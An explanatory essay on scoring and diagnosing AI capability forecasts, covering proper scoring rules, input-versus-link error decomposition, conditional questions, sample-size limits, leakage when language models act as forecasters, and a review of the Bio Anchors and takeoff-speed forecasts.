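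A forecast of $x$, together with a forecast of $y$ for every possible $x$, determines their joint distribution. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (Dawid and Musio, 2014) points out that a sum of proper scores for marginal and conditional forecasts is also proper. The sum is strictly proper if every score in it is and the forecasts together determine the joint distribution. A forecaster therefore cannot expect to gain by misstating either part.

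With two inputs, training compute $c$ and algorithmic progress $a$, the rule has three terms:

$$\log p(c, a, y) = \log p(c) + \log p(a \mid c) + \log p(y \mid c, a).$$

The middle term rewards knowing how the inputs move together. The two forecasters described earlier gave the same intervals for compute and algorithms, but one treated them as independent and the other gave them a correlation of 0.8. Ziel and Berk (2019) note in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* that scores of each quantity alone cannot identify the correlation between quantities, so such scores cannot distinguish these two forecasters. The middle term can distinguish them. If compute grows 8-fold and algorithms improve 4-fold, it is −0.44 for the first forecaster and 0.53 for the second, with algorithmic progress measured in OOM.

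### Two misses with the same headline score

Suppose the earlier forecaster, who expected 10 index points for each OOM of effective compute, now states their uncertainty and gives a headline forecast that fits their beliefs. Their forecast for the growth of effective compute, $x$, is normal with mean 1.0 OOM and standard deviation 0.3. Given $x$, their forecast for the index gain, $y$, is normal with mean $10x$ and standard deviation 2. Together these imply a headline forecast with mean 10 and variance $10^2 \times 0.3^2 + 2^2 = 13$, or a standard deviation of about 3.6.

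The logarithmic score of a normal forecast with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ is

$$-\ln\left(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}\right) - \frac{(\text{outcome} - \mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The index gains 17 points in both of the following cases, but effective compute grows by different amounts.

| | Compute grows by 1.6 OOM | Compute grows by 1.1 OOM |
|---|---|---|
| Headline score, $\log p(y)$ | −4.09 | −4.09 |
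| Input part, $\log p(x)$ | −1.71 | 0.23 |
| Link part, $\log p(y \mid x)$ | −1.74 | −6.11 |
| Joint score | −3.45 | −5.88 |

The headline score is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on $x$, but the parts show that the forecaster made different mistakes. With growth of 1.6 OOM, the input was two standard deviations above its forecast, and the link predicted 16 points, close to the actual 17. With growth of 1.1 OOM, the input forecast was good, but the link predicted only 11 points.

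The sizes of the input and link parts aren't comparable, because the input part uses density per OOM and the link part uses density per point. Their near equality in the first case therefore doesn't show that the input and the link were equally to blame. It is better to compare each part with the score that the forecaster would expect if their beliefs were right, which for a normal forecast is $-\ln(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}) - \tfrac{1}{2}$. That is −0.21 for the input and −2.11 for the link. In the first case, the input part is 1.5 below expectation and the link part is 0.4 above it. In the second, the input part is 0.4 above and the link part is 4.0 below.

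The parts add up to the joint score, not the headline score, so an analyst can't use them to work out what share of the headline score of −4.09 came from compute. To divide the 7-point miss, the analyst still needs the split for point forecasts.

### Using the spread to recognise chance

The forecaster's standard deviation of 2 describes how far the index might stray from the link's prediction once compute is known. A gain of 17 when the link predicts 16 is half a standard deviation away. The forecaster expects a deviation at least that large 62% of the time, so chance can explain it. A gain of 17 when the link predicts 11 is three standard deviations away, and a deviation at least that large should happen about once in 370 forecasts. Either something very unusual happened or the link was wrong, perhaps only because its standard deviation was too small.

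A forecaster with the same line but a standard deviation of 6 would have a link part of −3.2 in the second case instead of −6.1. In the first case, this caution would lower their link part from −1.7 to −2.7.

Waghmare and Ziegel describe how the average of any proper score, written as a penalty, is the sum of an entropy and a divergence. The entropy is the average penalty that even a perfect forecast receives because of chance, and the divergence is the extra penalty for a wrong forecast. Suppose the index really follows $10x + 3$, with a standard deviation of 2. In the link part of the forecaster's score, chance then adds an average penalty of 2.11 per forecast, and the missing 3 points add another $3^2/(2 \times 2^2) \approx 1.1$. These are averages, and a single outcome doesn't show how much of its penalty comes from each.

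The forecaster's spread also combines chance with uncertainty about the link between compute and the index. They may think that chance events such as release dates move the index by 1.2 points, and that their line could be off by 1.6 points. The combined spread is $\sqrt{1.2^2 + 1.6^2} = 2$ points, and the forecast gets the same score as if chance caused all of it. Over several forecasts, though, chance errors tend to cancel, while an error in the line carries over from one to the next. An interviewer can separate the two by asking, "If you knew the true relationship between compute and the index, how far off could your forecast still be?"

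### Choosing the order in advance

The chain rule works just as well in reverse:

$$\log p(x, y) = \log p(y) + \log p(x \mid y).$$

For the two cases this gives −4.09 + 0.63 and −4.09 − 1.80, the same joint scores as before. But the second term now measures how well the forecaster would have guessed compute after seeing the index, which doesn't help explain why the headline forecast was wrong.

Both versions are arithmetically valid, so the analyst has to choose the causal order, and should do so before the outcome is known. Otherwise someone who wants to defend the forecaster's link can pick whichever order makes it look better. The analyst also has to choose an order for the inputs, such as whether compute comes before algorithms.

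In long forecasts, capability can also drive compute, so the analyst should follow the order of events. With compute and index scores at two dates, the joint score becomes

$$\log p(x_1) + \log p(y_1 \mid x_1) + \log p(x_2 \mid x_1, y_1) + \log p(y_2 \mid x_1, y_1, x_2).$$

If the index rises faster than expected by the first date and companies then buy more chips, the third term scores the compute forecast the forecaster would have made after seeing the early rise. This way, a pessimistic link no longer counts as a second mistake about compute. The drawback is that the forecaster must answer more conditional questions.

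### Forecasts in percentiles or samples

The logarithmic score requires a density, but a survey usually collects only a few percentiles, so the analyst has to choose a curve that fits them. That choice can change the score a great deal. In the second case, the forecaster gave 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles but didn't specify the shape of the tails. A normal curve through those percentiles gives a link part of −6.1, while a curve with fatter tails (Student's t with three degrees of freedom) gives −5.0.

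The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, is less sensitive to the tails. If $F$ is the forecaster's cumulative distribution and $y$ the outcome, it is

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int \big(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\big)^2\, dz = E|Y - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}E|Y - Y'|,$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}$ is 1 if $y \le z$ and 0 otherwise, and $Y$ and $Y'$ are independent draws from the forecast. It is a penalty, so lower is better. The first expectation measures how far the forecast lies from the outcome, and the second credits the forecaster for admitting uncertainty. CRPS has the same unit as the quantity, and for a forecast of a single number it is simply the size of the error.

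One can also write CRPS as an average of penalties over all percentiles, as Alexander, Coulon and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules*, explain. If $q$ is the value the forecaster gave for the percentile $\alpha$, its penalty is

$$2\big(\mathbf{1}\{y \le q\} - \alpha\big)(q - y).$$

Averaging this over the three percentiles of the link forecast gives 0.68 points in the first case and 4.63 in the second. The full CRPS for the normal distribution gives 0.66 and 4.87. Three percentiles therefore come close to the full score here, and the analyst doesn't have to assume a shape for the tails.

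CRPS also has a counterpart to the chain rule. Roordink and Hess (2024), in *Scoring rule nets*, define a conditional CRPS that, in its simplest form, adds the CRPS of the first quantity to that of the second given the first:

$$\text{CRPS}\big(p(x), x\big) + \text{CRPS}\big(p(y \mid x), y\big).$$

In the first case, the input part is 0.44 OOM and the link part is 0.66 points. In the second, they are 0.08 OOM and 4.87 points. These parts give the same diagnosis as the logarithmic score. Adding them requires converting OOM into points, for example at 10 points per OOM, and the total still depends on the order of the variables. In the first case, the total is 5.0 points with the input first and 5.7 with the headline first, whereas the logarithmic score gives the same total in either order.

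### Scores for the whole joint distribution

Some forecasters give thousands of simulated futures instead of percentiles or a formula. Estimating a density from these samples is awkward when there are several quantities. According to *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022), practitioners usually prefer the energy score or the variogram score.

The energy score extends CRPS to several quantities by replacing the size of a difference with the straight-line distance between two points:

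$$\text{ES}(F, \mathbf{y}) = E\|\mathbf{Y} - \mathbf{y}\| - \tfrac{1}{2}E\|\mathbf{Y} - \mathbf{Y}'\|.$$

Here $\mathbf{y}$ is the list of all outcomes, including both the inputs and the headline. To calculate the energy score from samples, an analyst takes the average distance from the samples to $\mathbf{y}$ and subtracts half the average distance between pairs of samples. The score is strictly proper, so on average the true joint distribution scores better than any other.

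The variogram score compares differences between quantities:

$$\text{VS}(F, \mathbf{y}) = \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\big(|y_i - y_j|^p - E|Y_i - Y_j|^p\big)^2.$$

The weights $w_{ij}$ set how much each pair counts, and $p$ is often ½. If two quantities move together, the difference between them stays small, so a forecaster who thinks they are independent will expect differences that are too large.

Because the variogram score depends only on differences between quantities, it misses any error they all share. In the earlier example, the forecasts of compute and algorithms were both 0.3 OOM too low, so the difference between them was right and the variogram score would be the same as if both forecasts had been correct. This is a serious weakness for scoring AI forecasts, because their errors probably tend to go in the same direction.

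Researchers disagree about how well the energy score detects wrong dependence. Alexander and colleagues cite work by Pinson and Tastu in which the worst case considered, mistaking a perfect correlation for none, changed the energy score by only 7%. In their own simulations, based on eight series each of commodity prices, exchange rates and interest rates, the variogram score with $p = ½$ was best at telling right models from wrong ones. Ziel and Berk, however, found that the energy score detects wrong dependence comparatively well. They argue that the percentage change in a score means little by itself, because even a small change is easy to detect if the difference between two forecasts' scores varies little from case to case, which a statistical test can check.

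The table compares the scores on the index example, where the original forecaster is right about everything and compute and the index have a correlation of 0.83. A second forecaster gives the same forecast for each quantity but treats the two as independent. For the energy and variogram scores, each quantity is scaled to have a standard deviation of 1.

| Score | What it can detect | Average effect of ignoring the correlation |
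|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | Any error, with heavy penalties in the tails | 0.59 lower |
| CRPS of each quantity alone | Errors in the separate forecasts | None |
| Conditional CRPS | Input errors and link errors | Link part rises from 1.1 to 2.0 points |
| Energy | Any error in principle, but wrong dependence only weakly | 3% higher |
| Variogram, $p = ½$ | Wrong dependence, but not a shared bias | 2.8 times as high |

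To trace a miss, I would use the logarithmic score if forecasters supply a distribution, and conditional CRPS if they supply percentiles. The energy and variogram scores each give one number for the whole joint forecast, without separate scores for the input and the link, so they are more useful for checking dependence. *Learning joint predictive distributions from observations with coordinate-aware covariance bounds* (2026) applies such a check to weather forecasts. It keeps the spread of each quantity fixed, replaces the forecast correlations with zero or with fixed past correlations, and scores the result again to show what the forecast correlations added.

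An analyst can also estimate the link part from samples, by keeping only the simulated futures in which compute came out near its actual value. The link is hardest to assess when that value was a surprise, because few futures come close to it. Out of 1,000 futures drawn from the forecaster's beliefs, about 125 would have compute within 0.05 OOM of 1.1, but only 18 would be that close to 1.6.

### Conditional questions

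Instead of asking for a complete joint forecast, survey organisers can ask a question such as "If a training run exceeds 10²⁸ FLOP by the end of 2028, will a model pass the threshold?" and void it if no such run happens. The forecasting website Metaculus asks such questions in pairs, one assuming the condition is met and the other assuming it isn't, and scores only the one whose assumption turns out to be true. Metaculus' *introducing conditional pairs* gives an example in which the community forecast a 56% chance that Alphabet's market value would fall if the search engine Bing reached a 5% market share, and 44% if it didn't. If Bing falls short and Alphabet's value declines, only the 44% forecast is scored.

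Voiding gives forecasters a reason to answer honestly, since a voided answer carries no penalty and they don't know in advance which answers will count. But it gives them little reason to put effort into unlikely conditions. If a condition has a 2% chance of occurring, the forecaster has a 98% chance of earning nothing for that effort, and a survey with 50 such questions will score one of them on average. Asking for one forecast if the condition occurs and another if it doesn't ensures that one of the two is scored. Metaculus' *Conditional Cup* (2023) planned to collect forecasts on both branches of about 60 questions over 14 months, or about 120 conditional forecasts, of which at most half could be scored.

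The alternative is to score the condition as well. Take the earlier forecaster who gave a 40% chance of the large training run, and an 80% chance of passing the threshold with it and 30% without it. The run doesn't happen, but a model passes anyway. The joint score is

$$\ln 0.6 + \ln 0.3 \approx -0.51 - 1.20 = -1.71.$$

Every question now yields a score, and forecasters have a reason to think about the condition too. But the 80% remains untested, just as if the organisers had voided it, so there is no more evidence about the link. Scoring the whole joint forecast helps with sample size only when the forecaster's link covers every value of the input, like the line of 10 points per OOM, because the same line can then be tested at any amount of compute.

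A yes-or-no condition can also hide the difference between input error and link error. Metaculus allows the headline to be a quantity, but the condition must be binary. If the index forecaster is asked for the gain given that effective compute grows by more than 1.0 OOM, their beliefs imply an average of 12.4 points. Growth of 1.1 and growth of 1.6 both meet the condition, so a gain of 17 earns the same score in either case, and the score can't show whether the input or the link was wrong. Narrower bands would restore that distinction but would leave more questions void.

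It is harder to get honest forecasts when the forecasts decide which condition comes true. Suppose a government will cap training runs at 10²⁸ FLOP if experts see more than a 10% chance of dangerous capabilities above that level. An expert who can forecast well with the cap but poorly without it could report 15% just to bring the cap into force, so that their weaker forecast is never scored. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that no scoring rule guarantees an incentive to be truthful when a fixed rule turns forecasts into a decision.

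One solution is to leave the decision partly to chance, so that every option has some probability of being chosen and scored. According to *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023), this means sometimes taking an action that is worse according to the forecasts. Few governments would accept that for training runs. The paper proposes scoring forecasts of a proxy for the decision's consequences, chosen so that it can be observed whatever the decision is. Experts may also care about the decision itself, as employees of an AI company might care about a cap on compute. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) presents scoring rules for that situation. The problem is probably small for most surveys of AI forecasters, because their conditional answers don't directly determine how much compute anyone may use.

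### Units and weights

Changing units shifts a logarithmic score by the same amount for everyone. If the analyst measures effective compute in natural logarithms instead of OOM, every input part falls by 0.83. The gap between two forecasters' scores stays the same, as does the gap between a forecaster's score and the score they expected. But the input part changes relative to the link part, which is another reason not to compare the two directly.

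The choice of units can determine the result of the energy score. In both index cases, the outcome is 7 points from the index forecast, but it is 0.6 OOM from the compute forecast in the first case and 0.1 OOM in the second. With compute in OOM and the index in points, the straight-line distances to the centre of the forecast are 7.03 and 7.00, so the compute error barely affects them. If the analyst measures compute in hundredths of an OOM, the compute error dominates the distances.

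The usual remedy is to divide each quantity by a typical spread, such as its past variation. The organisers should fix this spread in advance, and it must be the same for all forecasters, because dividing by each forecaster's own stated spread would reward vague forecasts. An honest normal forecast has an average CRPS of 0.56 standard deviations, but a forecaster could reduce that to 0.23 of their stated standard deviation by stating an extremely wide interval.

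Organisers can also give the parts different weights. If forecasters state the input and the link separately, the weighted sum of their scores stays proper for any positive weights, because each score is proper. The weights still affect who wins and where forecasters spend their time. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes critics of Metaculus who accepted that its scoring rule was proper but objected that it gave forecasters the wrong incentives about which questions to answer and how much effort to put in. On many questions, a forecaster could gain points even after being as wrong as possible, so someone who wanted points would answer every question.

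A survey with many inputs can produce the same problem. Suppose an hour of research would raise a forecaster's expected headline score by 0.3, while the same hour spread over four inputs would raise each input's expected score by 0.1. With equal weights, working on the inputs adds 0.4 to the expected total, so the forecaster neglects the headline, which is the number people care about. An hour spent on the headline adds more only if the headline's weight is more than 1.33 times the weight of each input.

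The chain rule also has a gap as a reward scheme. The input and link parts together score the headline implied by a forecaster's beliefs, but not the headline they stated. If those two parts determine the whole reward, a forecaster can state any headline without reducing their reward. The organisers should therefore score the stated headline separately and give it a large share of the reward, perhaps half. Honest forecasters face no conflict, because reporting the same beliefs gives them their best expected score on all three items.

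## Checking that a diagnosis is more than chance

Suppose 100 people forecast a benchmark score for the end of 2028 and almost all of them are too low. For 90 of them, most of the error disappears when the analyst replaces their forecast of training compute with the actual figure. If companies happened to build far more compute than anyone expected, all 90 people missed because of the same surprise, and another 900 forecasters would probably have missed it too. The 90 errors then shouldn't count as 90 separate pieces of evidence that AI forecasters tend to get compute wrong.

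A standard formula shows how little the extra people add. If $n$ errors have the same spread and every pair of them has correlation $r$, their average is as informative as the average of

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

independent errors. With a correlation of 0.5, 100 forecasters are worth about two independent ones, and no number of forecasters is worth more than two. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed more generally that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. The correlation is probably high in AI forecasting. As Sarma and colleagues point out, forecasting communities and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors.

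Comparing the forecasters with one another doesn't solve this. An analyst might check whether the people who underestimated compute the most also underestimated the score the most. But each error is the actual value minus the forecast, and the actual values are the same for everyone, so the correlation between the errors equals the correlation between the forecasts. This correlation is useful for learning whether people who expected more compute also expected higher scores, but it doesn't depend on what happened in 2028, and the analyst could have calculated it before the deadline.

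### One miss and the usual cause of misses

The claim that input error accounts for one miss is much smaller than the claim that input errors are the usual cause of misses. To support the first, an analyst needs the forecaster's recorded link, good measurements of the actual inputs, and a remaining error small enough to be chance. The index forecaster's miss meets that standard. The forecaster expected effective compute to grow by 1.0 OOM and it grew by 1.6, but with the actual growth as its input, the recorded link came within a point of the outcome.

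A claim about what usually causes forecast errors needs evidence from many missed forecasts, with different surprises behind them. That is the claim that matters to someone deciding whether to fund better forecasts of compute or better research on how compute turns into capability.

Either claim is easy to produce if the analysis is chosen after the questions resolve. Four inputs can be corrected in 24 different orders, and there are several published estimates of algorithmic progress to choose from. Even if the four inputs are unrelated to the headline errors and independent of one another, there is a 19% chance that at least one will show a correlation that passes the usual 5% significance test. The organisers should therefore publish a dated plan before the questions resolve. It should specify the inputs, the order of correction, each forecaster's link, the source and date of the "actual"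 figures, and what result would count against the diagnosis.

### How many outcomes it takes

One test of the general claim is whether input errors and headline errors rise and fall together from one date to the next. If their true correlation is 0.5, input errors account for a quarter of the variance in headline errors. An 80% chance of detecting that correlation at the 5% level requires about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\operatorname{artanh}(0.5)}\right)^2 + 3 \approx 29$$

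outcomes. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The function artanh is Fisher's transformation, which gives the sample correlation a roughly bell-shaped distribution. As *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients* sets out, the method assumes that the pairs of values are independent and come from the same distribution. For a correlation of 0.3, the number rises to 85.

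How long it takes to collect 29 outcomes depends on the schedule.

| Schedule | Time to get the equivalent of 29 independent outcomes |
|---|---|
| One-year forecasts, once a year | 29 years |
| Three-month forecasts, once a quarter | 7¼ years |
| One-year forecasts, once a quarter | About 21 years |

The last schedule produces 29 resolved forecasts within eight years, but they overlap. A forecast made in January and one made in April share nine of their twelve months. If each quarter brings its own independent surprises, errors one, two and three quarters apart have correlations of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. This happens to both the input errors and the headline errors, so for estimating the correlation between them, the 29 forecasts are worth only

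$$\frac{29}{1 + 2\,(0.75^2 + 0.5^2 + 0.25^2)} \approx 10.5$$

independent ones. That is slightly better than the eight that yearly forecasts would give in the same time.

Quarterly questions are similar to what Sarma and colleagues recommend, which is frequent tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away. Seven years is optimistic, because a surprise about chip supply can last for several quarters. Quarterly questions can also give a confident answer about short forecasts that is misleading for long ones. A three-month forecast leaves little room for input error, since companies have often already trained the models that will set the score. Most of the misses will therefore come from the link or from chance, even if inputs cause most misses over five years.

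Adding more benchmarks for the same date helps less than it seems to, because a single event, such as a chip shortage, could lower the scores on all of them at once. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out that many questions about one period can depend on a single hidden event, such as an election, so that a few correct guesses determine a forecaster's whole score. They recommend using several separate periods, with new forecast dates as well as new resolution dates.

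### Correcting the input and forecasting again

A quicker check is to act on the diagnosis. If forecasters are wrong because they expect compute to grow too slowly, giving them a better compute forecast should improve their headline forecasts in the next round. The organisers can test this by giving a random half of the forecasters the better compute forecast and the other half equally detailed feedback on their headline errors alone.

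Without the comparison group, an improvement would prove little. People who do unusually badly in one round tend to do better in the next anyway, and anyone who learns that their forecast was too low can simply raise the next one. Sarma and colleagues report that in a series of benchmark forecasts run by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, machine learning researchers became better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters kept underestimating progress. The researchers' improvement doesn't show which belief they had corrected, if any.

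Even with random groups, the test can succeed for the wrong reason. Suppose compute grows no faster than everyone first expected, but better algorithms raise scores. People who raised their compute forecasts will also have raised their headline forecasts, which will turn out to be more accurate. The analyst should check that the compute forecasts became more accurate as well as the headline forecasts.

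### Revealing the actual inputs

The strongest test is an experiment in which all forecasters record their inputs, link and headline in advance. Once the actual inputs are known, the organisers share them, but not the outcome, with a randomly chosen group, then let everyone revise their headline. If the informed group's error falls by more than the other group's, the difference is the effect of knowing the inputs.

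Suppose the experiment includes a large group of people like the index forecaster, whose headline was 9 points too low. If the informed group moves from 8 to 16, as their recorded link implies, and the others stay at 8, knowing the inputs has removed 8 of the 9 points of error, including the incoherence. If the informed group moves only to 10, the link they recorded isn't the one they use when they forecast. Calculations from recorded answers can't detect this mismatch. The experiment therefore partly answers the objection that forecasters may invent inputs that played no part in their headline.

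With two inputs, the organisers can form four groups and tell one group nothing, one the first input, one the second, and one both. This directly measures the effect of correcting the inputs in either order. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation requires 63 people per group, or about 250 in total.

Algorithmic progress is a poor input to reveal, because researchers calculate it from the scores. A forecaster who learns both the compute and the algorithmic gain could work out the capability used to estimate that gain. Compute, spending and dataset size are safer, though a forecaster who hears that compute has boomed may still guess that capability has surged. To check for this, a third group could hear other encouraging news, such as strong sales of AI products. If their headline forecasts improve as much as those of the group that learned the compute figure, optimism explains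 the improvement better than compute does.

With random assignment, each participant adds data on how people use inputs. But the experiment has only one set of actual inputs and one outcome, so the organisers would have to repeat it on other dates to learn what usually causes forecasting errors.

### Taking part after the outcome is public

A company usually publishes benchmark scores on the day it releases a model, while estimates of training compute come later, if at all. By then most AI experts know the score, so they can't forecast it. The organisers could run a private test and withhold the result until the experiment is over. They could also recruit people who don't follow AI and exclude anyone who can recall the score, but the aim is to explain the errors of forecasters who do follow AI.

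The organisers could also use language models whose training ended before the outcome. They can ask the same model thousands of times, with and without the inputs, and earlier runs don't affect later ones. But all the runs come from one model, so they are closer to one forecaster than to thousands. The model may also connect the inputs to the forecast differently from any human expert.

The main risk is leakage, where the model gets information about the outcome. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) distinguishes leakage through the data supplied to a model from leakage through its weights, the numbers set during training. Search tools can cause the first kind even when results are filtered by date. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results restricted to before 2020 and got pages about American politics, although the date only became politically famous in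 2021. Stated training cutoffs are also unreliable. One version of GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, gave the date of a November 2023 meeting between Biden and Xi when the prompt named a later cutoff, though it may have guessed from earlier news.

Telling a model to ignore what it knows is no substitute for real ignorance. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) found this in tests of nine models on 470 resolved Metaculus questions.

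The usual check for leakage compares a model's accuracy on questions that resolved before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, ran a similar check on five leading models, using only questions that resolved after their cutoffs. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions. The models couldn't have memorised the answers, but they legitimately knew more about the months just after their training ended. Zhang and Stadie recommend looking for a sudden jump in error at the cutoff, or comparing the model with a similar one that cannot have seen the outcomes.

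They also show how much damage a little leakage can do. In their model, a leaked forecast is a mixture of the honest forecast and the outcome:

$$P = (1 - w)\,P_{\text{honest}} + w\,Y.$$

Here $Y$ is the outcome and $w$ is the weight on leaked information. The squared error is multiplied by $(1-w)^2$, so a weight of one half removes 75% of it. The reduction is largest for outcomes that surprised people, which analysts most want to diagnose.

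In the experiment that reveals inputs, leakage does the most harm if the inputs prompt recall. A compute figure, for example, might match an article about the new model in the forecaster's training data. If the error without recall is 9 points with or without the inputs, but seeing the figure leads the forecaster to give the recalled result a weight of one half, the informed runs will be only 4.5 points off. The inputs will then seem to explain half the miss, even though they explain none of it.

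A model's weights cannot contain information from after its release date, as Paleka and colleagues note. The organisers can therefore save a copy of an open-weight model when the survey begins and question it after the deadline without giving it search tools.

### Bias, information and noise

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) divides forecasting error differently. In its example, a forecaster gives the probability that two tosses of a fair coin will both land heads. Someone who knows nothing more should say 25%. Someone who sees the first toss will say 0% or 50%, depending on the result, and this variation reflects information. Someone who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 36%, which is bias. Someone who mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one will also say 0% or 50%, but this variation is noise.

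In the full model, an event happens when a hidden quantity $Z^*$ is positive, and the forecaster bases a probability on their own reading of the evidence, $Z$. The three components are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{bias} &= E[Z] - E[Z^*],\\
\text{information} &= \operatorname{Cov}(Z, Z^*),\\
\text{noise} &= \operatorname{Var}(Z) - \operatorname{Cov}(Z, Z^*).
\end{aligned}$$

Noise here means random variation in people's judgements. It doesn't include chance events in the world, such as a delayed release, which forecasters can't foresee and which limit their information.

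Satopää and colleagues applied the model to a geopolitical forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. They compared groups of forecasters on 87 to 191 yes-or-no questions, using forecasts from 30 days before each question resolved. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. For the less accurate groups, removing all noise would have cut the score by roughly 50%, removing bias by about 25%, and having full information by the remaining 25%.

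Training, teamwork and selecting the best forecasters all reduced noise, even though the training was designed to reduce bias. Untrained individuals averaged a Brier score of 0.19, compared with 0.08 for superforecasters. Lower noise accounted for more of that gap than lower bias and better information combined.

The model uses only forecasters' final probabilities, so it can't separate errors in their inputs from errors in their reasoning. One forecaster may expect too little compute every year, while another expects the right amount but underestimates what it will achieve. Both give probabilities that are too low, and both errors count as bias. Likewise, erratic guesses about compute and erratic reasoning from compute to scores both count as noise. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that half of a typical AI miss is noise and that inputs matter less.

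An analyst could combine the two approaches by applying the model once to forecasts of the inputs and again to headline forecasts made after forecasters learn the actual inputs. The results might show that compute forecasts are biased while links are mostly noisy. This would take many varied questions, because separating bias from noise on a single event is arguably impossible. The tournament covered subjects from bond yields to Ebola, and forecasts of different events had an average correlation of only 0.12. Questions about AI in the same year would depend on one another much more.

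Bias and noise also need different remedies. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, so it would do little to correct a shared tendency to expect too little compute.

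## Biological Anchors and the takeoff speeds model

In July 2020 Ajeya Cotra put the median date for transformative AI at about 2050, which most forecasters who work on the question now consider too late. Her forecast is unusually easy to examine input by input, because she published all its inputs. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) first estimates how much compute training transformative AI would need with the algorithms of 2020. It does this by comparing the task with biological quantities, such as the processing power of a human brain or all the computation in animal brains since the first neurons evolved. Cotra used six of these "anchors", and the one with the most weight has a median of about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. She then projected when a developer could afford that much compute, given trends in spending, the price of compute and algorithms. In the terms used so far,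 the growth rates are inputs and the compute requirement is the link.

Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, where she had also worked. His target was AI that can readily perform practically all cognitive tasks. In his version, investment surges once AI becomes useful, and AI takes over a growing share of the research that improves chips and algorithms. With the same distribution of compute requirements, his median date was 2043 and hers was 2053.

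### Forecast and later growth rates

The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed both forecasts in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). His later estimates come from John Crox, who updated Davidson's model in 2025 with trend data from Epoch AI. The table gives Alexander's figures, except for the training compute forecast, which is the forecast total divided by the forecast for algorithms.

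| Growth per year | Forecast | Later estimate | Gap in OOM per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2.8× | 3.6× | 0.11 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3× | 3.0× | 0.36 |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× | 0.47 |

In logarithms, the share of the gap that comes from algorithms is

$$\frac{\log_{10}(3.0/1.3)}{\log_{10}(10.7/3.6)} \approx \frac{0.36}{0.47} \approx 0.77.$$

By these figures, algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the error in forecast growth. Alexander concludes that Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of compute, and that the forecast failed because of its estimate of algorithmic progress.

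Crox gives different totals, 12× a year for actual growth in effective compute and 2.5× for Davidson's original settings. The difference between 10.7× and 12× hardly matters and probably comes from training compute. Crox points out that Epoch AI's trends for spending (2.6× a year) and compute per dollar (1.35×) multiply to only 3.5×, while its direct estimate for growth in training compute is 4.6×.

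The forecast totals of 3.6× and 2.5× are harder to reconcile. In Davidson's simplest calculation, which leaves out automation, effective compute grows by 0.7 OOM (5×) a year at first and by 0.4 OOM (2.5×) a year once companies can no longer devote a larger share of the world's AI chips to one training run. The 3.6× could be some average of those rates. It could also be a slip, since Alexander gives the same figure for the actual growth of training compute.

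Cotra's own settings favour the lower total. As Epoch AI describes them, the price of compute halves every 2.5 years, spending doubles every two years after 2025, and algorithms double in efficiency every two to three years. Taking 2.5 years for algorithms, effective compute grows each year by a factor of

$$2^{\,1/2.5 \,+\, 1/2 \,+\, 1/2.5} = 2^{1.3} \approx 2.5.$$

The case that algorithms are the source of the error is weaker with Crox's totals. Davidson's 2.5× is roughly 2× for training compute multiplied by 1.25× for algorithms, and the 12× is roughly 4× for training compute multiplied by 3× for algorithms. Algorithms then account for 0.38 of the 0.68 orders of magnitude between the two totals, or a little over half.

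Cotra also expected a burst of spending before 2025, which a single yearly rate doesn't show. One of her spreadsheets has the largest run of 2025 costing a billion dollars at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, or 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP, so she expected training compute to grow about 5-fold a year over that period. The largest real runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. Her forecast of training compute therefore looks fairly good so far, and most of the shortfall in effective compute does seem to come from algorithms. The error in her training compute forecast is mainly in the slower growth she expected after 2025.

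This analysis assumes that the actual rate of algorithmic progress was 3×, but published estimates differ by more than a factor of ten. One commenter on *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60x per year* thought 60× was too high but 3× too low. Ranking the two errors doesn't require a precise rate. Algorithms remain the larger error if the true rate was above about 1.7× using Alexander's totals, or above about 2.5× using Crox's, though the second threshold is uncomfortably close to 3×.

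### How Cotra arrived at her figure

Cotra's main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown on image recognition. They rebuilt six leading models from 2012 to 2019 and trained each one until it matched AlexNet, the best network of 2012. The 2019 model needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had. Across the six models, the compute required halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 1.7× a year. Cotra also had a second-hand summary of an older study of six fields, which gave halving times from 13 to 36 months.

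She then lowered the rate to about 1.3× a year, which is a halving time of 32 months, twice as long as Hernandez and Brown had measured. She reasoned that researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but can't test improvements on a transformative model that doesn't exist yet, so they have to hope that gains on other tasks carry over. She also thought such a model might need separate advances in vision, language and motor control.

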